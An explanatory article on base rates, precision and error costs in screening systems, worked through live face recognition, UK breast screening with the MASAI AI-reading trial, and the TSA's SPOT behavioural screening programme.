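# Base rates and error costs in automated detection of wrongdoers in public spaces

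## How the errors of a screening system are counted

A screening system checks everyone who passes a certain point to find a few. Clinics have long screened healthy people for disease, and many shops, stadiums, stations and police forces now use software to screen the public for wrongdoers. In live face recognition, cameras film people as they walk by and software compares each face with images on a watchlist of people the operator wants to find. Weapon scanners at entrances use sensors and software to flag people and bags that may be concealing a gun or a knife. Behaviour detection software searches camera footage for conduct that looks suspicious. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), it depends on a collection of videos that someone has already labelled "suspicious".

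Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces with live face recognition in 2024, according to POST, the science and technology office of the UK Parliament. They also ran 252,798 searches that year with retrospective face recognition, in which an officer checks a stored image, such as a still from a shop camera, against a database after an event. An officer running a retrospective search usually already has a crime and a picture of a suspect, whereas a live camera scans whoever walks past, and almost none of them are people the police want.

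### Four outcomes and four rates

A target is the person or object that the operator wants to find, such as someone on a watchlist or a concealed gun. The software computes a score for each person who passes (in face recognition, a measure of how alike two faces are) and raises an alert to signal a possible target when the score is above a threshold, which the operator can adjust. Each scan has one of four outcomes. An alert on a target is a true alert, and an alert on anyone else is a false alert. A target who passes without an alert is a missed target. The fourth outcome, which applies to nearly everybody, is no alert on a non-target.

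Four rates describe how a system does. They differ mainly in what one divides by.

| Rate | How to work it out | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | targets scanned ÷ everyone scanned | prevalence |
| Detection rate | true alerts ÷ targets scanned | sensitivity, true recognition rate, true positive identification rate (TPIR) |
| False alert rate | false alerts ÷ non-targets scanned | false positive rate, false positive identification rate (FPIR) |
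| Precision | true alerts ÷ all alerts | positive predictive value |

A steward who receives an alert does not know whether the person is a target. Precision is the probability that the person is a target, given the alert. The detection rate is the probability of an alert when the person is a target, and the false alert rate is the probability of an alert when the person is not.

Official definitions of the false alert rate differ slightly. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a glossary for forces in England and Wales, divides false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of one product by the UK's measurement institute, divides them by the number of non-targets who pass. In a crowd of 50,000 with five targets, the denominators are 50,000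 and 49,995, so the difference is negligible. It would matter only if targets made up a sizeable part of the crowd.

A more serious difficulty is that an operator cannot count misses, because a wanted person who walks past without an alert looks like everyone else in the crowd. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) therefore states that a force can measure its detection rate only by "seeding". The force puts known people, such as officers, on a special watchlist, sends them through the crowd and counts how often the system detects them. A force that has not done this can publish its false alerts and precision, but it has no basis for a detection rate.

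Alerts also have to be sorted into true and false. In human review, an officer compares the two pictures before anyone acts on the alert, which removes some false alerts. Officers discover others only after stopping the person and asking for identification, and some alerts are never resolved because the person walks off before anyone reaches them. Precision therefore depends somewhat on who sorts the alerts and how they count the unresolved ones.

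### Precision in a stadium

Suppose 50,000 spectators pass the cameras at a stadium match, five of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90% of targets. Over many such matches, the system would average 4.5 true alerts and 0.5 missed targets per match. The false alert rate determines how many of the other 49,995 spectators trigger an alert.

Even at a false alert rate of 1%, the staff in this stadium receive about 500 false alerts and four or five correct ones.

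| False alert rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% |

The College of Policing advises that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. In this stadium, a force with a rate of exactly 0.1% would flag about eleven innocent spectators for each target it found.

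The same steps with letters give the general formula. Let N be the number of people scanned, b the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alert rate. There are N × b targets, and they cause N × b × d true alerts. There are N × (1 − b) non-targets, and they cause N × (1 − b) × f false alerts. Precision is the true alerts over all alerts, and N cancels:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

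This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for the probability of something given evidence for it. Because N cancels, the system has the same precision in a crowd of 5,000 as in a crowd of five million if the base rates are the same. The number of innocent people flagged still grows with the crowd.

Precision is above one half when true alerts outnumber false ones, that is, when b × d is larger than (1 − b) × f. When targets are rare, 1 − b is very close to 1, so **most alerts are true only when the false alert rate is below the base rate times the detection rate.** In the stadium that product is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.009%, so precision is just under half in the row with a 0.01% false alert rate. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, expresses the same condition as a limit on how many people one can screen for a given number of targets before the alerts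 stop being worth acting on.

Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds, which separates the accuracy of the system from the share of targets in the crowd. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alert rate, or how many times more likely the system is to flag a target than a non-target. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that a person was a target before the scan gives the odds after an alert. In the stadium, with a 0.1% false alert rate, the ratio is 900 and the odds before the scan are 5 to 49,995, or about 1 to 10,000. The odds after an alert are about 900 to 10,000, a probability of about 8%, as in the table.

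*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses this to set a required standard. At a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 for an alert to be right half the time. At the stadium's base rate of one in 10,000, it must be at least 9,999. The paper is about the scores that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, whose ratios Pollanen puts at roughly 2 to 6, so it is not evidence that scanners fail. Good face matchers reach ratios in the thousands. But the same arithmetic applies to both, as does another measure from the paper, the inverse of precision. For the courts, this is the number of people they must detain to prevent one violent offence. For the stadium, at a 0.1% false alert rate, it is the number of people staff must stop to find one target, about twelve.

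### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all scans, with or without an alert, that gave the right result. When targets are rare, this figure mostly reflects non-targets who pass without an alert. The stadium system with a 0.1% false alert rate is 99.90% accurate, even though more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the five targets among 50,000 spectators.

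The empty box, which never raises an alert, gets every target wrong. The system removes one of these errors for each target it detects and adds one for each false alert. It therefore makes fewer errors than the box only if its true alerts outnumber its false ones, that is, if its precision is above one half.

Facewatch, a British company that supplies live face recognition to retailers, claims 99.98% accuracy and has sent more than 50,000 alerts, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). If the remaining 0.02% is the share of alerts that are wrong, there would be about ten errors in 50,000 alerts. If it is the share of shoppers the system gets wrong, there would be 200 errors for every million shoppers, and one would need the base rate to know whether most alerts are right.

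The blog post *Facial recognition* (2026) estimates that base rate at one theft in 10,000 shop visits, using a high estimate of two million thefts a year and some 20 billion visits. A system that flagged no one would then be 99.99% accurate, which is better than the advertised 99.98%. If the 0.02% error rate applied equally to thieves and to everyone else, 10,000 visits would produce about one true alert and two false ones. The estimate is rough, and it counts thefts, whereas Facewatch looks for people already on its list, who may appear more or less often than that. The post suggests that the company may have measured accuracy on a test set with similar numbers of shoplifters and other people. A shopkeeper could learn very little from such a figure about how the system would perform in a shop.

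Even someone who avoids the word "accuracy" has to choose a denominator for the error rate. In the stadium example with a 0.1% false alert rate, the 50 false alerts are 0.1% of the people scanned and 92% of the alerts. A spectator can use the 0.1% to judge how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake, while a steward deciding whether to stop someone the system has flagged needs the 92%, which is the chance that the alert is false.

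Public arguments about face recognition often come down to whether false alerts are counted as a share of alerts or of faces scanned. *Facial recognition* (Lumley, 2019), a short piece by a biostatistician, explains how one set of Metropolitan Police trials could produce both the newspapers' error rate of four in five and the force's rate of 1 in 1,000. It adds that switching the software off would lower the per-face rate further. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects to the per-face rate because it doesn't reflect how many alerts were right. The objection matters less when false alerts are rare by both measures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, which is 0.0003% of the faces scanned and about 0.5% of the alerts.

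Judging an alert by the quality of the system alone, without considering how rare the targets are, is called the base rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on automatic inspection of structures, describes the fallacy as a tendency to ignore or underweight the general probability of an event in favour of specific evidence. The idea comes from psychology. In a 1973 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told some participants that a set of personal descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Both groups gave nearly the same odds that a particular description belonged to an engineer.

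Lawyers call a closely related mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an innocent person is flagged with the chance that a flagged person is innocent. In the stadium, the system flags only one innocent person in 1,000, but a flagged person has a 92% chance of being innocent.

### The threshold and the cost of each error

The scores of targets and non-targets overlap. A wanted man may look down at his phone as he passes and score low, while a stranger who resembles another wanted man scores high. If the operator raises the threshold, fewer strangers cause alerts but more targets get through. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Because the scores overlap, no threshold removes both errors, and a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false alert rate at the same threshold. The College of Policing warns forces and vendors against focusing too much on the detection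 rate, because this may produce too many false alerts to manage.

Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alert rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so the same AUC can go with very different levels of precision. In an example from Pollanen's 2026 paper, an AUC of about 0.70 goes with a precision of roughly 70% when half the people are positive cases, 25% when a tenth are and 10% when 3% are. He also proves that rescaling the scores, for example so that they read as probabilities, does not change the likelihood ratio at each threshold, because people stay in the same order and the same ones score above it.

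The size of the watchlist is a separate setting with a similar effect. Each extra image is another face a stranger might resemble, and the National Physical Laboratory treats the false alert rate as proportional to the number of images while the rate is small. At one threshold, it reports a detection rate of 89% and a false alert rate of one in 5,700 with 18,000 images, or one in 57,000 with 1,800. In the stadium example, with the same five targets on either list, these rates give a precision of about a third with the long list and about five in six with the short one. Adding thousands of people who are unlikely to come to the match raises the false alert rate but hardly changes the base rate.

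Where the threshold ought to be depends on what each error costs. Suppose someone must decide whether to act on an alert, and the person has probability p of being a target. Write C_false for the harm of acting against a non-target and C_miss for the harm of letting a target go. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it does harm only if the person is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, and rearranging gives the rule:

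act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The cost ratio, C_miss divided by C_false, is the number of false alerts one would accept to avoid one missed target. If the stadium's managers think that missing a banned hooligan is 20 times as bad as stopping an innocent fan for two minutes, they should act on an alert when the probability that the person flagged is banned exceeds 1/21, just under 5%. With a false alert rate of 0.1%, that probability averages 8%, which is enough to act on. With a false alert rate of 1%, it averages under 1%, and only managers with a cost ratio above about 110 could defend acting. If acting meant throwing the fan out, C_false would be much larger, and the same alert might no longer justify it.

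Precision averages over every alert, including those with very high scores. An alert that barely clears the threshold is less likely to be correct than the average one, so a system can have a precision of 8% while its weakest alerts fall below 5%. The best threshold is the score at which an alert has exactly the minimum probability the rule requires.

The rule is uncontroversial, but how to weigh the two kinds of error is not. A missed thief harms the shop and a false alert harms the shopper, but the shop sets the threshold. The formula also treats a miss as harm that acting would have prevented, which is doubtful if staff would have arrived too late or the target was not going to do anything that day. Lumley points out that medicine tolerates screening tests with worse error rates than the police trials had, but that patients consent to the test and to whatever follows. People in a street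 usually haven't consented to either.

Asking the public does not settle the cost ratio. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, report a representative survey of 1,550 adults in Finland about the automatic screening of passenger records. From the answers, they estimated that people would find a false alert rate of 14.7% in air travel and 9.7% at sea justified for the sake of safety. A stadium with a false alert rate of 14.7% would flag more than 7,000 innocent spectators to find its four or five targets. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, and they doubt how well people can weigh privacy harms that happen to somebody else. That doubt seems fair, since few respondents probably imagined being wrongly flagged themselves.

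### When the same people pass again and again

All the rates so far apply to a single scan. A commuter who crosses a station concourse with cameras twice every working day passes them about 500 times a year. If each pass carries a chance f of a false alert and the passes are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without one is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one false alert is the rest:

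1 − (1 − f)^n

At a false alert rate of 0.1%, the commuter has a 39% chance of at least one false alert over a year. The chance falls to 5% at a rate of 0.01%, and to about 0.5% at a rate of 0.001%. At the 0.1% rate, a visitor who passes five times in the year also has a chance of about 0.5%.

Exposure, or how often a system scans a person or group, matters as much as the false alert rate. If two groups have the same false alert rate but the cameras stand where one of them lives and shops, that group will get most of the false alerts. Disparities between groups can come from exposure as well as from the false alert rate or the detection rate, and a laboratory test of the software will not reveal differences in exposure.

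Exposure matters even more in systems that add up many small coincidences about a person, such as places visited or payments made. Pollanen (2025) compares two hypothetical neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The system checks 100 indicators for each person and flags anyone who matches at least three. The chance of an innocent match on each indicator is 0.5% in one neighbourhood and 2% in the other, where surveillance is heavier. The system produces about 1,400 false alerts in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, because an alert requires several matches and each match is more likely there. Pollanen did not check this theoretical example against data from a working surveillance system.

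The weak part of the repeated-scan formula is its assumption that scans are independent. A face that resembles a watchlist image on Monday will still resemble it on Tuesday. If 10,000 commuters each pass the camera 500 times a year and the false alert rate is 0.1%, there will be about 5,000 false alerts whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, about 3,900 commuters get at least one false alert and hardly anyone gets more than three. If the errors belong entirely to particular faces, ten commuters cause an alert on every one of their 500 passes and the other 9,990 never cause one.

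A test by the National Physical Laboratory suggests that false alerts tend to fall on the same people. The evaluators used video of 401 volunteers, who had been told to walk past police cameras ten times each, and compared it with a watchlist of about 180,000 images. At one threshold, only three volunteers had any false alert. The published false alert rate, scaled to a list of that size, implies about seven false alerts over some 4,000 walks. If those seven had been scattered at random, they would almost certainly have landed on six or seven different people. The numbers are small, and the seven is inferred from the published rate.

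Pollanen, who applies the formula to a crowd that passes once, argues that dependence between people makes a false alert somewhere in the crowd more likely than the formula implies. If the false alert rate is fixed, dependence makes one less likely, as with the commuters, because the same total number of errors falls on fewer people. The formula therefore overstates the risk for most people and greatly understates it for the few who look like someone on the list. A shopper who resembles a listed person can expect false alerts in every branch that uses the same watchlist until somebody removes the image or raises the threshold.

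## Breast cancer screening: a programme that measures its own errors

Breast screening is probably the best-documented mass search for something rare. Every three years, the NHS invites women in the UK aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two specialists normally read the images, and if they see a possible sign of cancer, the clinic asks the woman to come back for more tests. This is called a recall, and it is the equivalent of an alert. Staff then take more images and, if they are still worried, a biopsy (a small tissue sample). Most women whose cancer is missed at screening later fall ill and see a doctor, so the programme can count its misses as well as its false alerts.

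### From 1,000 mammograms to ten cancers

According to Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026), 133,339 women in Wales had a mammogram in the year to March 2024. Clinics recalled 4,816 of them, of whom 2,351 had a needle biopsy and 41 needed a surgical one. Screening found cancer in 1,303 women.

| Stage | Women per 1,000 screened | Share in whom the clinic found cancer |
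|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 1,000 | 1% |
| Recall | 36 | 27% |
| Needle biopsy | 18 | 55% |
| Cancer found | 10 | |

The last column gives the precision at each stage. Of the 36 women recalled, 18 learn that they are healthy without a needle biopsy and another eight learn it only after one. The 55% assumes that practically every woman found to have cancer had a needle biopsy, as is normal. NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025) reports 68,664 recalls and 16,677 cancers in England for the same year, a similar precision of 24%. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers for the following year, or 9.0 per 1,000 women.

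The 26 healthy women whom Welsh clinics recalled are about 2.7% of all the healthy women screened, which is the false alert rate. In the stadium example, with five targets among 50,000 spectators, the same rate would mean more than 1,300 false alerts for about four true ones. That rate is workable in a clinic because roughly 13 women in 1,000 have a cancer that the mammogram finds or that appears before the next one, a base rate more than a hundred times the stadium's.

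Mammography is still less accurate, in the everyday sense, than a test that never raises an alert. It gets about 29 women in 1,000 wrong, recalling 26 who don't have cancer and missing three who do, whereas a test that never raised an alert would be wrong only for the 13 with cancer. Nobody would replace mammography with such a test, because missing a cancer is so much worse than recalling a healthy woman.

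Precision also depends on which women attend. Welsh clinics found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women aged 50 to 54 and 12.4 per 1,000 aged 65 to 70. Among women who had asked for a mammogram or come through their GP, they found 18.6 per 1,000, and 37% of those recalled had cancer. Most of these women are probably older, since almost two thirds of such women in England are over 70, according to Breast Cancer Now's *What we've learnt from the latest breast screening data*. The base rate can also be lower than in Wales. In *Impact of the second reader*, a study of 99,013 women, the recall rate was 3.6%, as in Wales, but clinics found only 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women and precision at recall was 20%.

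A woman's first mammogram is more likely to produce a false alert than later ones. In Wales, 17% of the women recalled after a first screen had cancer, compared with 30% after later screens. Public Health Wales explains that readers have no earlier images of a new patient for comparison. With an older image, a reader can ignore a harmless shadow that has not changed in three years.

If false recalls are independent from one screening to the next, a woman in Wales who attends all seven times she is invited has about a 16% chance of at least one false recall.

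### Finding out what the mammogram missed

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, after a normal result. To count them, a programme has to learn about diagnoses made elsewhere. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) describes how the UK's regional screening centres regularly exchanged records with cancer registries. Among women aged 50 to 64 with a normal mammogram, it reports 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the first year, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third.

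The number of misses a programme records therefore depends on how long it keeps counting. At these rates, a programme that finds nine cancers per 1,000 women would have a detection rate of 94% if it stopped counting after one year, and 76% if it stopped after three.

The detection rate also depends on what counts as a miss. The official guidance *Breast screening* (2024) puts interval cancers in England at about three per 1,000 women screened. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they see no cancer in about 80% of cases. In 13% they see a sign so faint that most readers would have missed it, and in 7% they see one that most would have caught. The detection rate is 75% if all interval cancers count as misses, 94% if only those with a visible sign count, and 98% if only the 7% do. The 98% figure is a fair measure of the radiologists' performance, but 75% is closer to what a woman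 would want to know before relying on a normal result. Some of the tumours counted as misses in the 75% figure may not have existed at the time of screening.

Hindsight makes a faint shadow look obvious, so the guidance requires at least two reviewers to study the old images independently before they see the ones from the diagnosis. Even so, units are reviewing their own service's work, and they seem to judge differently. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, an official note from 2020, mentions a national survey that found differences in how units classify these cancers. Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, studied 55,010 women who attended one UK site. Of about 225 interval cancers that were classified, reviewers judged only one obviously malignant on the earlier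 mammogram, far below the national 7%. Perhaps the readers there were very good, or the reviewers were lenient.

Screening at the site also missed a larger share of cancers in women with dense breasts. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. Based on figures from Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues, screening found 285 of the 366 cancers (78%) in women with less dense breasts and 178 of 356 (50%) in women with dense breasts. The researchers counted cancers up to 40 months after the mammogram and included non-invasive ones, so both rates are lower than the national definition would give, but the gap between them is large.

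The 2025 guidance *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* gives a woman the right to the results of the review. If the cancer was plainly visible and the readers missed it, the service must write to her and offer a meeting with a clinician who did not read her images.

### When a correct detection does no good

Some of the ten cancers in the table grow very slowly or stop growing, and the women who have them would have died of something else without knowing about them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. The mammogram and the biopsy were both right, so the finding counts as a true positive in the precision figure.

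Doctors can't reliably tell which cancers are harmless, so they treat nearly all of them. In Northern Ireland, 448 of the 468 women with an invasive cancer found by screening in 2023-24 had surgery, and 61 of them lost a breast, according to the Public Health Agency's *BSP Annual Report 2023-24* (2026). An overdiagnosed woman goes through the surgery and the fear without any benefit. She is likely to believe screening saved her life, because nothing in her own case could show otherwise.

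The best-known British estimates come from the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening, chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, which reported in 2012. The panel pooled the old randomised trials and estimated that screening cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 20%. The Public Health Agency summarises the results as one death prevented for every 235 women invited, or every 180 who attend, and three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented. For every 10,000 women invited over 20 years from the age of 50, the panel estimated that screening prevents 43 deaths and overdiagnoses 129 women.

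The NHS's leaflet at the time estimated that each year screening saved 1,300 lives nationwide and led to 4,000 women being offered treatment they did not need. Understanding Uncertainty's *A visualisation of the information in NHS Breast Cancer Screening leaflet* called such leaflets close to a revolution in how patients receive information. English clinics also recalled about 52,000 women without cancer in 2023-24. *Tackling the uptake challenge* (2026), an NHS policy paper, still estimates that screening prevents 1,300 deaths a year, which works out to about 40 false recalls for each death prevented.

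Other researchers have estimated both higher and lower ratios than the panel's three women overdiagnosed for each death prevented. In a 2013 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Peter Gøtzsche and Karsten Jørgensen put it at ten to one. Euroscreen, a group of European screening researchers, estimated in 2012 that screening prevents seven to nine deaths for every four women it overdiagnoses. Marc Ryser and colleagues (2022) modelled American clinic data and estimated that about 15% of the cancers found by screening every two years are overdiagnosed. In more than half of these cases, the cancer would have progressed, but the woman would have died of another cause before it produced symptoms.

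The dispute has lasted partly because nobody can observe overdiagnosis directly. It shows up only as an excess of cancers in the screened group that persists for years after screening stops. Many trials offered the control group a mammogram at the end, which found harmless cancers there too and hid part of the excess. The panel therefore relied on three trials that hadn't done this. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen gave more weight to the trials they thought had the soundest randomisation, and these showed less benefit. Most of the trials are also decades old, and treatment has improved a lot since, so screening probably has fewer deaths left to prevent.

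### How many healthy women to recall

Recall rates vary widely between programmes. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites a 2003 comparison in which the recall rate after a first mammogram ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States. The American rate has remained high. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network, reported a rate of 11.6% for all screening mammograms between 2007 and 2013, with 5.1 cancers found per 1,000. Fewer than one in 20 of the women recalled had cancer, compared with about one in four in Wales and England.

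A lower threshold clearly accounts for much of this gap, but American women also often start screening at 40 and go every year or two, so each mammogram has fewer new cancers to find. The lower threshold seems to bring little benefit. Earlier comparisons cited in the same paper did not find significantly better detection where recall was high. Modelling described in *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* suggests that in England a recall rate of 7% at the first screen and 4% at later ones is enough to find 99% of the cancers that screening can detect. Recalling more women adds a few cases, mainly the less aggressive forms of DCIS, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Many of these may be harmless, so a lower threshold can add overdiagnosis as well as false alerts.

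A rough calculation shows how much worse than a false recall a miss would have to be to justify a high recall rate. About 0.6 women per 1,000 have an interval cancer that left some sign on the earlier mammogram. If Welsh clinics recalled 11.6% of women instead of 3.6%, and if this caught every one of those cancers, which is a generous assumption, they would recall 80 more women per 1,000 and find 0.6 more cancers. That is about 130 false recalls for each extra cancer, so a programme that chose to do this would be treating a missed cancer as at least 130 times as bad as a false recall.

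Some women would accept 130 needless recalls, spread across 130 people, to find one more cancer early, so the trade is not obviously unreasonable. The British programme has in effect decided against it, since its standards cap recalls at 9% for first screens and 4% for later ones. It also sets a minimum number of invasive cancers that clinics should find, so a unit cannot meet the standards by recalling nobody. Experience may allow a programme to cut false alerts without missing many more cancers. In Flanders, according to *Flemish breast cancer screening programme*, the recall rate at later screens fell by about 5% a year between 2002 and 2016, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 held steady.

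### Reading mammograms with AI: the MASAI trial

Unlike most AI systems for detecting wrongdoers, mammography software has been tested in a randomised trial. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the women were aged 40 to 74, and that the software gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

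So the software's score determined how much human attention an image received, not whom to recall. A needlessly high score took up some of a radiologist's time but did not by itself bring a woman back to the clinic.

The detection results came out in 2025. The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), included the interval cancer results.

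| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Precision at recall | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading than those without, while the false alert rate was 1.5% in both groups. This is the result one hopes for from a better system, since lowering the threshold would usually raise false alerts too.

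The interval cancers are harder to interpret. The trial was designed to show only that reading with AI was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it did, but many headlines announced a 12% cut. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

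With AI the radiologists found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at the next mammogram, and finding them a year or two earlier may help. Others may be overdiagnosed, particularly as 23 of the 76 were non-invasive. Following both groups through later rounds could separate these explanations, provided radiologists kept reading the control group's images without AI. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers outside the slow-growing luminal A subtype, which is encouraging but based on even fewer cases.

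According to *Tackling the uptake challenge*, England is now running a larger test, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, to see whether one specialist with AI can safely replace two.

### Are suspects like tumours?

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. Its ten criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease are still the usual starting point. The disease should be an important problem with a detectable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops from there. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities to provide it, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable in relation to other medical spending, and screening should be a continuing process. Only two of the ten criteria concern the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the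 people who take it.

A vendor who demonstrates an accurate scanner has therefore addressed only a small part of the list. Breast screening doesn't meet every requirement on it either. Overdiagnosis happens because doctors still cannot predict how an early cancer will develop.

Applying the criteria to the search for wrongdoers shows how much the case for mammography depends on the conditions in which it is offered. Consent is the clearest difference. NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening* explains that of every 100 women screened, four will need further tests and one of those four will have cancer. It also describes overdiagnosis as the main risk. A woman can read this and ignore the invitation, or stop the X-ray halfway. Someone walking through a station with cameras usually gets a sign at most, and can refuse only by going another way.

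Screening is also meant to benefit the women screened, so each woman can weigh the risk of a false recall against the chance of an early diagnosis. With face recognition, a true alert is generally bad for the person flagged, and the benefit goes to victims, shopkeepers or the public. An innocent fan benefits from a safer stadium, but one who looks like a banned hooligan bears far more of the burden than other fans. A correct police alert may also lead to no arrest, which is the closest equivalent to overdiagnosis in street policing.

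The comparison is more favourable to the scanners on the second test. An identity document can often show within minutes who a matched person is, and a bag search can show whether there is a gun. A woman recalled after screening may wait up to three weeks for her assessment, and about half of those who go have a needle biopsy. Biopsy and further imaging can also be wrong. In Flanders, 9.6% of interval cancers among women screened in 2014 came after a recall at which the clinic had cleared the patient. If staff handled every false face match with a short, polite question, each one would probably do less harm than a false recall. No such test exists for software that flags suspicious behaviour, because a search cannot show what somebody intended to do.

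The count of misses is the hardest part of breast screening to copy with cameras in public spaces. When a missed tumour grows and the woman becomes ill, a hospital records the diagnosis and a registry can match it to her old mammogram. If the cameras miss a thief and nobody catches him later, there is no record to match with the footage. He may also have covered his face because he knew about the cameras, whereas a tumour cannot deliberately evade screening. Seeding the crowd with volunteers is only a partial substitute, because volunteers asked to walk past normally may be easier to detect than someone trying to avoid detection.

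## Airport screening by behaviour and travel records

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at American airports, began trying to pick out dangerous passengers by how they looked and behaved, under a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). Human officers gave passengers a score and acted when it passed a threshold, much as a scanner does. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined SPOT several times, so there is a public record of what happened to the people officers flagged. Unlike a breast screening service, the TSA had no registry from which it could learn whom it had missed.

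### Points for nervousness

According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), officers worked in pairs along the queue and had about 30 seconds for each passenger. They memorised a list of behaviours and features of appearance that the TSA took as signs of stress, fear or deception, and added up the points for each sign in their heads. If both officers scored a passenger above a threshold, even for different signs, they and other screeners questioned the passenger and searched their body and bags. If the score then rose past a higher threshold, the officers called the police, who could check for warrants, make an arrest or let the passenger go.

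The TSA set the points by professional judgement after consulting researchers and police, but nobody tested the list before officers began using it widely in late 2006. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose research the TSA cited in support of the list, told GAO it was not clear that the points could work in an airport, because no one had done credible research on the question. By March 2010 the TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 161 airports, at a cost of $212 million a year.

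### What two billion boardings produced

Between May 2004 and August 2008, passengers boarded flights about two billion times at airports with SPOT. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) gives a later count from 49 airports.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | October 2010 to September 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for questioning and a search | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Passed on to police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
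| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of referrals | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A referral, the equivalent of an alert, took 13 minutes on average. In both periods, more than 99% of the passengers officers pulled aside were not arrested.

The 0.7% figure is SPOT's precision only if everyone arrested counts as a target. Police made 427 of the 1,083 arrests because the person was in the country illegally, 209 on outstanding warrants, 166 for fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. Other reasons included drunkenness, theft and undeclared cash. TSA officials could not link any of the arrests to terrorism or to a threat to aviation, so if only terrorists count as targets, SPOT had no known true alerts.

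The Intercept (2015) obtained a TSA document in which nearly 90% of one set of arrests were for being in the country illegally. People involved in the programme told the outlet that this was unsurprising, because the TSA had partly modelled the checklist on immigration and drug enforcement. Someone without papers has good reason to look nervous in front of a uniformed officer, so SPOT officers may have been fairly good at noticing fear, including fear of the officers themselves.

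Even the arrests are hard to interpret without a comparison, since police who checked thousands of randomly chosen passengers would also find some with warrants or false papers. GAO concluded that nobody could tell whether the TSA's successes were any better than those random selection would have produced.

Auditors found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through airports with SPOT, on at least 23 occasions. SPOT's referral database held no names, so the auditors could not tell from it whether officers had questioned any of them. Some were travelling to train or fight abroad and had no plan to harm the plane, so they may have been calm.

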